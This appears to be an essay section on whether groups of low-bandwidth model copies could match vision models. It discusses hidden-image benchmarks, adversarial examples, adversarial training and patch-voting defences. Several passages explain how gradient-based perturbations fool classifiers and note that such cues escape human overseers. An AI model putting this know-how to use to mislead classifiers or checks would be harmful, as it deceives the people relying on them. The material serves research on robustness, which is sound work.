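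Program-writing systems divide the work in a way that looks more like amplification. Given a question such as "How many cats are on the sofa?", a language model writes a short program that finds the sofa, finds the cats, checks which cats are on the sofa and counts them. Each step calls a vision tool. ViperGPT, from 2023, is an early example. The model that writes the program does not need to see the picture. The question would fit within the limit of about ten words, but a description of the available tools would not, so several copies would have to share the planning.

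If the question is only whether a photograph shows a cat, the program may contain a single call to a cat detector. The system then doesn't split up the recognition task, because an ordinary network does all of it. Program-writing systems show that a planner with good tools can answer complex questions about a picture it hasn't seen. The question for amplification is whether the group can build the cat detector.

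Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that tools can't make up for poor vision, because a language model that calls tools still does its important reasoning in words. They think reasoning in words is enough for naming a cat on a table but not for judging whether two lines cross, since a network trained to match images with captions tends to drop details that people seldom describe.

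Gao and colleagues propose that a system should keep access to the original picture, decide where to look as it reasons, and look again whenever it needs more detail. A group of copies using pointers can already do some of this, but it lacks a good way to recognise what it finds. Gao and colleagues also want the system to look before a network reduces the picture to words, whereas the copies report their findings in short messages.

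### Pictures written out as text

A text-only language model can also receive a picture as a list of pixel values, a drawing made of keyboard characters, or vector code, which gives instructions such as "draw a circle here". The model reads the whole input at once, so its position differs from that of a low-bandwidth group, even though nothing in the input looks like a picture. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels in 16 shades takes 784 numbers, or 3,136 bits, which is more than 30 times the generous limit for one copy. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150,000 numbers.

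If a model trained mostly on text could recognise a picture from a list of its pixel values, this would show that image recognition doesn't require a component built for vision, and that knowledge learned from text can apply to an unfamiliar form of input. It would leave open whether many small readings can replace a single reading of the whole image, because the model can compare any value in the list with any other.

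Character drawings and vector code leave less of the task to the model, because the person or program that produced them has already found the object's outline and separated it from the background. A cat's head, for example, may already be written as a circle with two triangles. In a test of amplification, the group would have to turn the pixels into circles and triangles itself.

ARC-AGI-2 is a collection of coloured-grid puzzles in which a model must find the rule behind a pattern. Gao and colleagues note that the model can treat the cells as separate symbols, which avoids most of the difficulty of seeing. High scores on these puzzles are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can recognise photographs, where the difficult step is deciding which pixels belong to the same object.

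### Pictures that defeated models in 2025

Models that can describe a photograph fluently have failed on pictures that people can read. Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, made 112 pictures in which a word or an object is hidden in an ordinary scene. A picture might look like a city street from close up, but from across the room the buildings spell "New York". Li and colleagues asked 11 models whether anything was hidden, and none found more than 5.36% of the words or of the objects. The models did little better when given the correct answer and asked whether it was there, or when told to zoom out.

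Shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, with no other change, let the models find between 91% and 100% of the hidden words and objects. Adjusting the brightness and contrast, as squinting might, almost never worked.

A low-bandwidth group could also shrink a picture by averaging blocks of pixels, as in the search for the cat on the sofa. It would still have to recognise the word in the smaller picture, but it might not share the models' weakness if one of the copies thinks to ask what the picture looks like from far away.

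Gao and colleagues tested 15 models on 490 pictures of four kinds: hidden text, distorted letters on curved surfaces, coloured-dot patterns like those in colour-blindness tests, and merged Chinese characters. No model got more than 2.5% of any kind right on the first attempt. When models had 32 attempts at each picture, the highest score was 5%.

The researchers then retrained different parts of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Retraining only the part that processes language left the model's first-attempt accuracy below 1% on the first three kinds of picture. Retraining only the part that processes the image raised it to between 86.7% and 94.0%. The improvement did not carry over to tasks with different visual styles.

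The experiment suggests that the main problem was what the image part extracted. The connection to the language part stayed the same during the successful retraining, and it still passed on what the model needed to name the hidden text. This conclusion is narrower than that of Gao and colleagues, who take the experiment as support for their claim that converting a picture into a form suited to language destroys important details.

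These failures may be out of date, because both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper by Gao and colleagues appeared at a 2026 conference but reports those older results. Li and colleagues' remedy is also simple enough that a system able to edit pictures could apply it unaided. The scores are good evidence that models with strong average performance had unexpected gaps in 2025, but they can't establish that current models have the same gaps.

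Lu and colleagues tested models on simple shapes hidden in the layout of a scene. GPT-4o identified 15% of the shapes, Gemini 2.0 Flash 21%, and the network trained on gradually clearer pictures 36%. Both larger models have since had several successors, so the same caution applies to these results.

### Small changes that mislead a network

Adversarial examples are a more general problem, because an attacker can often make one from an ordinary picture. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains the usual method. Training a network involves calculating how to change its weights to reduce its error, and an attacker can use the same calculation to find how to change the picture's pixels to increase the error. Each pixel becomes very slightly lighter or darker, and a person sees no difference.

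A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it takes a photograph with 10,000 pixels in 256 shades, multiplies each pixel's value by a weight of either +1 or −1, and adds up the results. If each pixel randomly gets one shade brighter or darker, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 100. An attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel with a positive weight by one shade and darken the rest by one shade, so that every change raises the total and it moves by 10,000.

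A low-bandwidth group that ran this classifier would be just as easy to fool, because a copy that read a shade of 132 instead of 131 would see nothing suspicious.

Researchers disagree about why networks have this weakness. One suggestion is that training leaves random quirks in a network, but these wouldn't explain why an altered picture that fools one network often fools others. The essay describes an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that supports a different account. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, such as a picture of a bird that had been altered so that a classifier called it a bicycle, and was labelled "bicycle". The network did well on ordinary photographs, so the alterations must contain patterns that help to predict the category, even though people don't notice them.

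If this account is right, a network can be accurate partly because it uses information that people ignore. That information would help a system match people's accuracy by other means, but it would also give attackers something to exploit that a human overseer can't see.

People and networks sometimes give strange pictures the same label. In 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people adversarial pictures that earlier researchers had called totally unrecognisable. Given the network's label and one alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and ran further experiments. They found agreement was weak overall and depended heavily on which pictures and labels the researchers chose. They also made pictures that people and networks recognised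 in completely different ways.

A reviewer of their paper replied that both results could be right, because people can recognise these pictures better than by guessing and still be far from seeing them as a network does. The reviewers also asked how often two networks agree, since low agreement between people and one network means little without that comparison.

### Why equal accuracy doesn't mean equal reliability

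Average accuracy measures how often a system is right about pictures that turn up naturally, but an attacker looks for pictures that the system gets wrong. Suppose a person and a network each classify 95% of ordinary photographs correctly, but an attacker can slightly alter nine out of ten photographs so that the network misclassifies them. The network's accuracy under attack is then at most 10%, even though its average accuracy matches the person's.

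Testing a network on a larger number of ordinary pictures may not reveal the problem. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in a high-dimensional space, one with a radius of 1 and the other 1.3. The network made no mistakes on ten million random points, but it still misclassified some points on each sphere.

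No errors in ten million random trials suggests an error rate below about three in ten million. This bound doesn't cover deliberate attacks, because an attacker can use the network's own calculations to find inputs it gets wrong. Christiano guessed that deliberate testing finds attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, but he was referring to people questioning a careful overseer. It would be unsafe to assume the same range for a trained network, including one produced by distillation.

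One defence is to include the attacks in training. If θ stands for the network's weights, x for a picture, y for its label and δ for a change no larger than ε, the aim is to choose θ to minimise the average value of

max over |δ| ≤ ε of Loss(θ, x + δ, y).

Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. Their training program repeatedly looked for the most damaging small change to each picture, then adjusted the weights so that the network got the altered picture right. To fool the resulting network, an attacker had to make changes that people could understand, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 to make it look like a 4 or a 7. Some other kinds of attack still worked.

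Guy Gaziv and colleagues later trained networks on photographs in a similar way, and found that changes designed to fool these networks also altered what people saw. The changes were up to 30 units in size, while two different photographs from ImageNet are typically about 130 units apart. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The training apparently made the networks more like human vision, but the experiment also showed that changes this small can mislead people, at least when they see a picture for less than a second.

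In 2018, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, disagreed about how far such training could go. Yudkowsky expected that networks trained on human labels would always keep "weird squiggles", inputs that a powerful enough search could find and that would make them fail. He thought more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano thought that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most pictures correctly, but that with both, training on attacks would work. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* presents Gaziv's result as a sign that Christiano may be right, but does not treat the question as settled.

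A commenter on the essay was less hopeful. This kind of training needs a list of the changes an attacker may make and a correct label for every altered picture. Researchers assume that the original label still applies after small changes, but someone has to look at pictures with larger changes to label them. An amplified group could supply those labels if it classified altered pictures reliably, but a group that got its answers from an ordinary network would repeat the network's mistakes.

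Splitting up a picture can make some attacks easier to limit. Suppose each of the 576 patches of 33 by 33 pixels has a yes-or-no vote for every category. A sticker of 32 by 32 pixels can overlap at most 64 patches, so it could remove at most 64 votes from "cat" and add at most 64 to "dog". If "cat" leads "dog" by more than 128 votes, no sticker of that size can make "dog" win. The copies can check this by subtraction, without knowing what the sticker looks like.

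The guarantee depends on each vote being based only on its own patch, and it covers only changes confined to one small area. An attacker who slightly alters every pixel can affect all 576 votes, and then the count gives no protection.
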